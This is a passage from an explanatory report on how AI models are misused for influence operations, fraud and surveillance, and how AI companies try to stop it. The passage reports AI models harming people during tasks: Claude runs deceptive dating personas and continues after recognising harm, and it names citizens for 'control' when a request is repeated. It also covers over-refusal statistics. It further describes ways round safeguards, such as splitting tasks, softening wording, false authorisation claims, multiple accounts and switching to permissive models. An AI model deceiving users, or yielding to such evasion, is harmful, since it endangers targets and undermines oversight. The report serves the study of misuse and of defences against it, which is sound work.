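In the GTG-84005 campaign, an Istanbul technology company used Claude to build an election manipulation platform, mainly for use in Malaysia, and sold access to it. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target disputes over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site. The operators invented intelligence dossiers that accused an opposition politician and civil society groups of wrongdoing.

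This case also shows that online popularity can be misleading. The platform could generate artificial views, and one request was for a million on a single politician's account. Its dashboard recorded figures in the millions for a senior official. Anthropic couldn't verify them, but a client who saw only the dashboard could easily have thought the campaign a great success. Anthropic found no evidence that the material had reached real communities and rated the campaign Category Two.

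The GTG-04001 campaign had a real audience. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner reports that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. The scripts praised Russia and the Central African government and attacked France and the opposition. Most of them read like the work of local journalists. Claude also drafted staff contracts requiring loyalty to the president and Russia, scored employees' articles and recommended whom to dismiss.

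Anthropic put the operation in Category Four because the station broadcast the material every day, and Telegram channels and local news outlets repeated it. Anthropic gives no listening figures. The station had been on air for years before anyone there could have used Claude, so AI didn't create its audience. Claude apparently allowed one coordinator to do writing and management work that would otherwise have needed more people.

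The fourth case, GTG-84006, involved private conversations. Anthropic connected it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and its political wing. The operators had an AI agent impersonate a real activist. It studied about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then discussed politics with his contacts, who apparently didn't know AI was involved. The operators also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. They sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history, and used about 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of them.

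Anthropic rated this operation Category Two because it saw the public material spread only through the group's own media and supporting accounts. The rating doesn't measure the danger to the activist's contacts. A critic of the Iranian government who confides in a false friend could face arrest if the messages or profiles leaked, even if no one else read the group's propaganda.

### What OpenAI found in 2026

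OpenAI published four reports with influence cases between February and October: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) in February, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October.

| Report | Campaign | Main known use of ChatGPT | What followed | Category |
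|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina | Articles and comments | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post, but some regional news sites ran articles | Low Four |
| February | Pro-Russian commentary on African politics | Long articles and posts | Little response on social media, but African news sites ran articles | Low Four |
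| February | Posts for Rybar, a Russian network, and other accounts | Translations and short posts | Between 57 and over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High Three |
| February | Chinese "cyber special operations" | Editing progress reports | Little response to most posts, but claims of harm to dissidents | Not rated |
| June | Chinese posts about American data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons | Little or no response | One |
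| August | Russian promotion of a supposed expert institute | Posts advertising its website | Few views for most posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each of several Telegram channels | Low Three |
| October | Russian-run "research centre" in Latin America | Internal reports | Fact-checks and official denials | Five |
| October | Fake journalists in a campaign from Iran | Pitching articles | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, often with few comments | Four |

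In the Rybar case, one of the operators asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single request, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the text. The posts weren't identical, so wording may have contributed, but it is very unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference by itself.

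A report by the Chinese user in the February case, who appeared to work with the police, also supports the argument that distribution, not writing, limits mass influence. The user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3 percent, had received over 300 shares or comments. These figures come from the operators themselves, but they had little reason to understate their results.

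The operators of the June campaigns tried to exploit a real American debate about data centres by posting as ordinary people worried about electricity bills. OpenAI has an interest in this debate because it is raising large sums to build them, as CyberScoop points out. But in its report, OpenAI doesn't blame foreign propaganda for public opposition to data centres, and it admits that the campaigns had little effect.

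In the August case, the campaign used AI only for posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel and ranked countries on a sovereignty index that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that researchers denied the affiliations the institute had given them. The Council on Foreign Relations judged the campaign's reach to be modest and reports that the institute disputes press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

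### The campaign that reached Category Five

Dark Clark, OpenAI's name for a Russian operation in Latin America, is the most serious operation the company has disclosed. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes its main asset, a front organisation called the Social Research Center. The operators seem to have run the centre through an invented leader named Mia Clark. Its Latin American employees did real research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region.

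Much of the campaign aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation. The operators circulated a fake recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released another in which a water company employee seemed to say that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. The Bolivian government denied this. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, writes that the operators also impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

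ChatGPT seems to have played a limited part in this campaign. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used it to write reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create campaign material, though they may have used other AI tools. The campaign's advantages were paid local staff, a plausible institution and well-timed fakes. An assistant could help with each, but a propagandist with only an assistant would still lack the staff.

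Johnson connects the high rating with the fact-checks and official denials. These are good evidence that the stories spread widely enough to worry officials, but weaker evidence of how many people believed them, since a cautious government might deny a rumour about drinking water before most residents had heard it.

### Comparing the ratings

The two companies don't always apply the scale in the same way. Anthropic put an automated fake news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. OpenAI describes Category Three as including some signs of a real audience, so it might have rated the same operation Category Two. Sources can also differ on a single set of ratings. CyberScoop lists the June campaigns as Category One and Category Two, while OpenAI's report places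 the activity in Category One. A difference of one category should therefore not carry much weight.

The highest ratings have risen since OpenAI's early disclosures. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the five campaigns in OpenAI's May 2024 report scored above 2. Four of the campaigns OpenAI disclosed in 2026 reached 4 or 5. As with the growth in extortion cases, the rise could reflect better detection or different choices about what to publish, as well as more effective operators.

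### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

In *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Morgan Wack and colleagues examined a propaganda website with ties to Russia before and after it started using generative AI. After the change, the site published more and covered a broader range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the newer articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

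This is some of the best available evidence that AI helped a real influence operation. It suggests that AI let the site produce more articles without making each one less persuasive. The before-and-after design can't rule out that the site's owners changed their budget or staff at the same time. The survey also gave people the articles to read, so it can't show whether the additional ones found any readers. The French agency's network is a reason not to assume that they did.

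### Why the dating network found so many people

In the dating app fraud, GTG-15001, at least 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The fraud involved at least 25,000 users, mainly in the United States, so each received an average of up to 94 messages, or nearly seven a day.

The dating app's users had installed it to meet someone, so they were hoping for messages from strangers. A fake citizen posting about electricity prices, by contrast, has to interrupt people who are looking at something else. The dating company also advertised its service as fully human, and users had little reason to expect otherwise.

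In this business, AI removed a different obstacle, the labor needed to answer every message. A human worker can keep up only so many conversations, but Claude could run thousands at once. The company still employed real people, about one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media, which reassured users who might otherwise have become suspicious. Faster writing helps much less with public political posts, where the main limit is distribution.

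A campaign that makes money from its targets can also spend it on finding more of them. In its February report, OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, that bought social media adverts aimed at Indonesian men with an interest in luxury. The adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and human workers using ChatGPT then took over much of the conversation. The scammers' messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI thinks the adverts were a key reason people responded. Propagandists can buy adverts too, but they don't earn the money back from readers, so their campaigns depend on a sponsor's budget.

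A fraudster also learns quickly whether a message worked, from whether money arrives. A political operator usually can't observe changes in opinion, and may have to satisfy a manager who can't either. In the Argentine campaign, instructions called for daily progress updates and 20 posts a day from every fake account. OpenAI thought the campaign was designed more to create the appearance of engagement than to achieve it. If a client pays for posts or views, a contractor can profit without persuading anyone, and the Malaysian platform's artificial views would suit that arrangement.

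Finally, a fraudster needs to persuade far fewer people than a political campaign does. If, hypothetically, 1 percent of 25,000 users spent $100 each, the company would collect $25,000 from 250 people. Swaying that many votes would rarely change the result of a national election.

The contrast is less clear-cut than it appears from the figures. Anthropic doesn't give the dating company's revenue or say how many users would have left if they had known the truth. Counting the 25,000 people who took part in conversations is also different from counting people who shared a political post. Anthropic's reports are unlikely to include dating scams that attracted nobody.

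A political operator could try to combine the two methods by winning people's trust first and raising politics later. The impersonation of the Iranian activist comes close, since his contacts already knew and presumably trusted him. No published experiment shows how well the combination would work. The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment barely changed anyone's views, but its users wanted help with everyday tasks and had no friendship with it. Someone who believes they are talking to a partner may respond quite differently.

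### Whether low engagement means low danger

The evidence suggests that publishing large amounts of AI-written text from unknown accounts seldom attracts many real readers. Concluding that covert political campaigns using AI are mostly harmless would require further assumptions about campaigns that ended early, went unnoticed or never sought a large audience.

Anthropic often sees a campaign while its operators are still planning it, and says that in several cases it intervened before they could build an audience. Those campaigns might have had low engagement because Anthropic stopped them early. This explanation is less convincing for the French agency's network. Most of its fake accounts dated from June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers campaigns it stopped from December 2025 onwards. The network therefore probably had at least four months and thousands of articles with which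 to find readers, although some networks take longer to grow.

Undetected campaigns are harder to judge, and outside tips led the companies to several of the known ones. All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to the radio operation, OpenAI alerted Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya, and Meta gave OpenAI the lead on the African articles. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, seems to have used generative AI to build influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Researchers learned of this from leaked internal documents, not from a threat report.

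Refusals can also push a campaign out of a company's view. In the Chinese case from February, ChatGPT declined to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. Weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and other reports by the user mentioned open-weight models running on local computers. OpenAI found matching posts online, but most had no engagement, and the most successful image it found on one art-sharing site had 108 views. In this case, at least, the campaign performed no better than those OpenAI could see.

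Campaigns that remain hidden may do better than those that were caught, because careful operators are harder to catch and perhaps better at their work. But a campaign that changed many people's behaviour would be more likely to attract journalists and officials, as Dark Clark did in Bolivia and Ecuador. Still, people may notice a false story without discovering its source. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that nobody had previously attributed the Latin American campaigns to Russia.

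Engagement is least useful as a measure of harm when the intended audience is very small, because a threatening message can do harm even if only one person reads it. The Chinese user's reports describe attempts to frighten individual critics of the government, including a fake obituary for a living dissident, and claim that some targets posted less or gave up altogether. OpenAI couldn't confirm every claim, but it found public traces of several of these efforts and thinks the claims "should not be taken lightly". This kind of harassment is closer to coercion than to persuasion, although it may appear in the same company report as ordinary propaganda.

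Other campaigns target a few powerful people. Anthropic linked one of these, GTG-84002, with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operator had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses, though the material served one side of the war in Sudan. Anthropic's accounts of the result differ. Its overview describes ghost-written testimony at a live session, but its case study says the company couldn't confirm whether any testimony reached its intended audience. The operation also had roughly 300 fake influencer accounts, but likes on those accounts wouldn't show whether diplomats believed the witnesses.

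The same problem arises with social engineering, meaning attempts to deceive particular people. In a case involving an account called Focus Lens News, OpenAI rated the public activity at the low end of Category Two but had too little evidence to assess the social engineering. A low rating can therefore be accurate for an operation's public activity but leave out the more dangerous part.

Campaigns that spread through established media are the clearest exception to the pattern of low reach. Anthropic found the widest real audiences where state outlets distributed the material, including by radio and television. Counts of likes and other online engagement would miss most listeners in Bangui. Newspapers and news sites can also make a story more credible, even if few people read it there. In the Argentine campaign, fake commenters attacked *Rolling Stone* for its reporting on the alleged cult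 leader and linked to a news article that supposedly refuted it. One of the campaign's operators had edited that article with ChatGPT the day before it appeared.

Even when a campaign gets into the media, it may not change opinions. The fake journalists in the campaign from Iran placed almost 100 articles, but many attracted few comments. Most African and Argentine readers may have skimmed or ignored the planted articles. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether the campaigns affect public opinion.

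Experiments suggest that most of the effect of an AI conversation on political views fades within months. That matters a great deal to someone trying to win an election next year, but it would matter much less to someone using a fake recording about the water supply to inflame a protest tonight.

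## What AI companies do to prevent misuse, and how well it works

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they use classifiers to check requests and answers. They also monitor accounts, limit who can use some models, ban offenders and warn one another. These safeguards stop a good deal of openly malicious use, but they work less well when someone hides the purpose or splits the task across many requests. The strongest classifiers cover mainly biology and hacking, so they offer little protection against manipulation. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can avoid all of these safeguards.

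### Refusal training

Refusals are most reliable when the request itself reveals the harm. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes one case in which Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of phishing pages and spyware. If there were exactly ten requests, the underlying refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 percent. Claude refused less consistently when the developer split the work into harmless-looking pieces across later sessions.

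In other operations, Claude refused the most extreme requests but helped with much of the rest:

| Operation | What Claude refused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants so that security forces would act against them | The operator switched to claims from anonymous sources |
| Election platform for Malaysia | Work on a dossier it had identified as political defamation | The operator softened the wording and kept building |
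| Recruitment aimed at Uyghur units in Syria | Covert interrogation and large-scale creation of fake personas | Claude still profiled people and wrote messages to them |
| Two Iranian surveillance units | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Claude still helped build many of the surveillance tools |
| Chinese operation linked to a police academy student | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | The user asked again, and Claude named ten citizens for "control" |

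A refusal can prevent serious harm even if the operation continues. For example, security forces might have arrested someone whom the radio station falsely named as a militant. These cases probably make refusals look less effective than they are, because people who give up after the first refusal are unlikely to appear in a threat report.

In controlled tests, Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, asked models for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating company bosses (*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, 2026). Each test was a series of requests, since a real fraud takes many steps. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that the institute tested 14 models and found that they gave little practical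 help. Open-weight models without guardrails helped most, and Mai and colleagues got more help by splitting a task into innocent-looking requests than by stating a criminal purpose.

Anthropic has also tested whether its models would run an influence operation by themselves. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an unofficial summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two scenarios with 70 success criteria each. It reports that the fully trained model refused both from the start and completed almost nothing. It adds that the model would have needed substantial human direction for most steps anyway. But the tasks plainly broke Anthropic's rules, whereas the Kenyan operator's requests for posts in batches of fifty looked much like ordinary marketing.

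Newer models don't always refuse more reliably. Anthropic found in safety tests that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it did about as well as its predecessor over longer conversations. Anthropic reported separately that Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline answers than Opus 4.8 in a new set of conversations about election integrity.

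According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall but was slightly more susceptible to harmful standing instructions. Both models handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the company writes those instructions. Many of the documented operators connected their own software to Claude and wrote the instructions themselves. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to be accurate weakened the case for conspiracy theories, but operators who write their own instructions can leave it out.

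People can also get past a model's refusals by falsely claiming to have permission. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests, describes Mythos 5.1's tendency to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify as a relative weakness. The criminal behind the August 2025 extortion operation falsely claimed that the break-ins were authorised security tests. A model can't contact the supposed client to check, so better training can only partly solve this problem.

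### Classifiers on requests and answers

Because a classifier is separate from the model, a jailbreak has to get past both. A company can train a classifier on examples of permitted and forbidden material and update it without retraining the model. When the classifier detects something harmful, the company can block the answer or pass the request to a less capable model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass some questions, including some about cybersecurity, to Opus 4.8.

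Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports an early test of classifiers that check a model's requests and answers. They cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The share of harmless requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took about 24 percent more computing. The attempts concerned dangerous weapons, so the result doesn't show how well the same method would detect blackmail or propaganda.

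Outside testers measured how long an expert needed to break the safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a search for universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that work across a range of harmful requests. The institute found one for every system it had tested, but the time required varied enormously:

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
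|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The same model, other misuse compared with biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight model compared with a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

In the first comparison, once the testers had found jailbreaks, they worked about equally well on both models, getting answers to 98 percent of harmful requests from the older model and 89 percent from the newer one. The newer model was therefore safer mostly because its jailbreak took more time and skill to find. The AI Security Institute expects novices to take far longer than its experts. It also warns that how often a model complies doesn't directly measure danger, because an answer may be wrong or too technical for the person who receives it.

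More capable models were not much harder to attack. Capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance among the systems in a public competition. The institute concluded that resistance depended mostly on how much effort a company had put into its defences.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Based on its published tests, Anthropic still judged it "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break the cybersecurity safeguards on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. A technique that lets experts defeat strong safeguards may still be too difficult for most criminals to use.

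There is some evidence that classifiers limit what real users can do. When a researcher in an unsupported country spent weeks planning risky experiments on bird flu, Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to its weakest models. The Chinese AI company Zhipu wanted to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up and turned to models that its staff considered less protected. Both cases involve subjects that Anthropic had chosen to guard heavily.

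A classifier for hacking may also prevent some extortion by stopping the break-in used to steal the material. It is less likely to stop someone who already has the stolen emails and wants help reading them. Besides the classifier it began building after the August 2025 case, Anthropic has added detections based on the habits of particular propagandists. These help it find accounts, but it hasn't published measurements of how well they stop manipulation or extortion in general. The ten-minute result for non-biological misuse gives reason to doubt that this protection is as strong as the protection against biological misuse.

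Manipulation is also harder than a weapon recipe to define for a classifier. Charities, businesses and political parties want persuasive writing every day, but few people have a legitimate need for a weapon recipe.

### Monitoring accounts and patterns

The dating app fraud is the clearest example of misuse that a check on single requests will miss. The app's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-playing service, and Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the charges were visible within any one exchange. Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation investigators sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but continued anyway.

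Looking at the accounts together showed that thousands of personas were working for the same business, with instructions never to admit they were automated. Companies can find such patterns by comparing conversations, payment details, timing and repeated instructions. Investigators linked about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one French agency partly because the sites shared a technical setup.

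A company can detect misuse more reliably by counting an account's flagged requests than by judging each request alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier flags 10 percent of a disguised propagandist's requests and 2 percent of everyone else's. If the company blocked only flagged requests, the propagandist would still get answers to 90 percent. But over 200 requests each, the propagandist would collect about 20 flags and an ordinary user about 4. If the company investigated every account with at least 12 flags, it would catch about 98 percent of such propagandists and investigate fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary users.

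The method fails if the propagandist divides the work among enough accounts. The operator behind the fake news in Bangladesh used 29, so each account would make about seven of the 200 requests and usually collect no more than one flag. A company therefore has to link the accounts before it can add up their flags. The calculation also assumes that the flags are independent of one another. A novelist writing about a blackmailer might trigger the classifier repeatedly, and by this measure would look more like a criminal than like an average user.

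One account may carry requests from many people. Anthropic found one reseller that sent Claude tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days. The Chinese company Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while its customers believed they were using its own model, Kimi. A company that monitors such an account sees many people's requests mixed together, and if it bans the account, it cuts off innocent customers along with guilty ones.

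Detecting misuse can also conflict with privacy. Some services promise not to keep what their customers write, which protects a lawyer's or journalist's confidential work but leaves investigators little to examine. Anthropic considers it necessary to retain some data to detect biological misuse. The same argument applies to manipulation, but the benefit has to be weighed against the risk that someone could steal millions of stored private conversations.

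### Identity checks and limited access

Identity checks make it harder to open dozens of accounts under invented names. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to prove who they are, and it bans those who fail. It hasn't published how many offenders the checks stop. The same report describes a criminal who defeated identity checks on other companies' services and collected verified accounts for later use, so the checks probably make misuse harder but don't rule it out.

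A company can also reserve its most capable systems for people it has approved. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5, but with some safeguards lifted so that these users can do work a classifier would otherwise block.

Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved the Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the safeguards, since the models became available only partway through the period the report covers and the general public couldn't use Mythos at all. Limiting access to these models also does little to prevent manipulation, because older and cheaper models already write persuasive text. Requiring a professional licence for help with persuasive writing would be impractical,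 since many people want that help for ordinary tasks such as writing a leaflet.

### Bans and warnings between companies

A ban cuts an operator off from the company's models, but it doesn't undo the work those models have already done. A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, which runs it on its own computers, so banning the consultant ended the design help but didn't stop the system. Extortionists keep the files they have stolen, and a propagandist's fake accounts remain online until a social media platform removes them.

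Determined users often return after being banned. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under different identities. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts. A ban might disrupt a typical blackmailer more, because both of these operators had far more resources.

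Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban them all together, to make it harder for the people involved to return. It also shares indicators, such as the web addresses and account names an operation uses, with other companies. OpenAI's tip about Kenya concerned people who had returned to OpenAI's service after earlier enforcement, and it led Anthropic to an account on its own service. After closing the dating network, Anthropic passed relevant details to the other AI companies involved and to Apple and Google, whose app stores had carried the apps.

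OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different models at different stages of an operation, which makes it useful for companies to share warnings. The companies report individual successes, but not how often a warning leads to a ban or how long offenders stay away. Outsiders can therefore tell that sharing sometimes works, but not how much misuse it prevents.

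### How company risk frameworks treat persuasion

The largest developers also publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. They disagree about whether persuasion should be one of those abilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* originally tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, when it revised the framework to concentrate on severe harms that are new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

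This decision is defensible because the harm from propaganda depends heavily on who distributes it, which a test of the model alone can't measure, and most campaigns OpenAI has exposed reached few people. But investigations usually start after the misuse does, and they can't reveal much about private conversations on other services, where the experiments suggest AI may be most persuasive. Testing before release would at least show whether a new model was much more persuasive than the last.

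Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory in March 2026, and kept it in the April 2026 version alongside those for weapons and hacking (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

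Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) used the tests by Akbulut and colleagues and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, because researchers must estimate from small bonuses and changes in ratings whether a model could cause serious harm. The word "substantially" also leaves room for disagreement about how large an effect would count.

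The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research, but not manipulation. Anthropic does include harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law on AI transparency.

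These differences matter less for present misuse than they may seem. The radio operation in Bangui needed scripts, contracts and staff evaluations, which many models can write. A model well below any threshold for exceptional powers of manipulation can still be useful to such an operator. To prevent ordinary misuse, the companies rely on their usage rules, which they enforce through refusals and monitoring.

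### How people get around company safeguards

Company safeguards don't restrict someone who runs an open-weight model privately, and the AI Security Institute notes that the developer can't fix a weakness in copies that other people already have. In July 2026 the institute reported that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap may matter even less for persuasion, since Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had already trained a small open-weight model to persuade as well as a much larger commercial one.

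Companies can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the institute found that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but further training could restore what the filtering had removed. Manipulation would be much harder to filter out, because a model learns how people influence one another from novels, adverts and political speeches, and removing all of these would damage its ability to write.

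Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Demand for such access is high enough that criminals also defraud the people trying to buy it. In one scheme Anthropic uncovered, customers paid for cheap access to Claude, but the sellers secretly gave them a different model and stole their login details.

Users can also switch providers when one refuses. The covert service for virologists automatically sent more permissive models the questions that Claude would probably refuse. People who can switch are limited by the safeguards of the most permissive model that is good enough for the job. A strict company still prevents its own model from helping with misuse, which matters most when that model is clearly better than the alternatives.

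The AI Security Institute argues that strong defences on the leading models can delay misuse, even if they can't prevent it permanently, and so give institutions time to prepare. This argument is convincing for abilities that only a few models have, but less so for writing a threat or a political post, which freely available models can already do. In those cases, a safeguard mainly deters people who are unwilling or unable to use another model.

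### The cost of refusing too much

A stricter filter would also obstruct legitimate users, because their requests can be the same as those of someone misusing the assistant. A thriller writer may need a believable ransom note, a journalist may want a summary of a politician's scandals, and a campaigner may want fifty versions of a message about electricity prices.

The available figures on mistaken refusals come mainly from science and computing. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that the model's safeguards affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Some users are affected far more than others. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions, and about 35 percent of the long professional tasks in another test. Users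 often received an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, so a refusal sometimes led to a weaker answer rather than none.

Safeguards that block more malicious requests can also block more harmless ones. In Anthropic's tests of coding requests related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Writers and campaigners probably face fewer mistaken refusals for now, because the strictest classifiers cover other subjects. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 refused very few harmless requests related to its general usage rules. That result doesn't measure how often the models refuse a journalist investigating extortion or a novelist whose villain commits it. Before extending strict classifiers to manipulation, a company could ask such writers to submit real requests from their work and publish the share that its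 safeguards block. People who meet too many refusals can move to an uncensored open-weight model, where no company would notice if one of them used it for blackmail.

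## Safeguards outside the AI companies: platforms, law and help for victims

An AI company can't refuse requests to an open-weight model that someone runs privately. But that person still has to reach people, and a blackmailer also needs damaging material and a way to collect money. Platforms, organisations that hold personal data, the police and victims can interrupt those steps whatever model the offender uses. Experiments show that warning people about manipulation in advance helps a little, though the effect fades within weeks or months. Several relevant laws are too new for anyone to know how much harm they prevent.

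### Keeping offenders away from their targets

Platforms can remove fake accounts without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote their messages. In July 2024 Meta announced that it had removed about 63,000 Nigerian Instagram accounts that were attempting financial sextortion. About 20 people ran one network of 2,500 accounts. Offenders must have lost time to the removals, but the number of accounts removed doesn't show how many threats were prevented, and reports of sextortion have kept rising.

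The evidence on political falsehoods is better. Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues found that less misinformation circulated afterwards, even among users who had followed the removed accounts but weren't removed themselves (*Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, 2024). The researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the removals from that of the attack. Many of the removed accounts also had established audiences, so removing a propagandist's unread accounts would presumably change much less.

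Limits on private messages interrupt sextortion before the offender has won any trust. Since September 2024, Instagram's default settings for teenagers have blocked messages from people they aren't connected to. These settings can't protect a teenager who gave a false age or who accepts a stranger posing as a classmate. In *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and several research and campaign groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers and judged that only eight worked fully. Meta disputed the findings.

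Some platforms have also loosened their protections. TikTok began allowing images in direct messages in 2025. Scripps News' *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder* (2026) reports that some recent changes by technology companies have left young people more vulnerable. In January 2025 Meta said it would end its US fact-checking programme, which had attached independent corrections to false posts.

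Labels on AI content often fail to reach viewers, and people who see them may be persuaded anyway. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a standard machine-readable mark to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed AI-written policy messages to 1,601 Americans. The messages moved views by an average of 9.7 points, and labels made no detectable difference, although nearly 95 percent of participants believed the labels. A label should matter more when the deception is about the content's origin, as with the fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador.

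### Reducing the material a blackmailer can use

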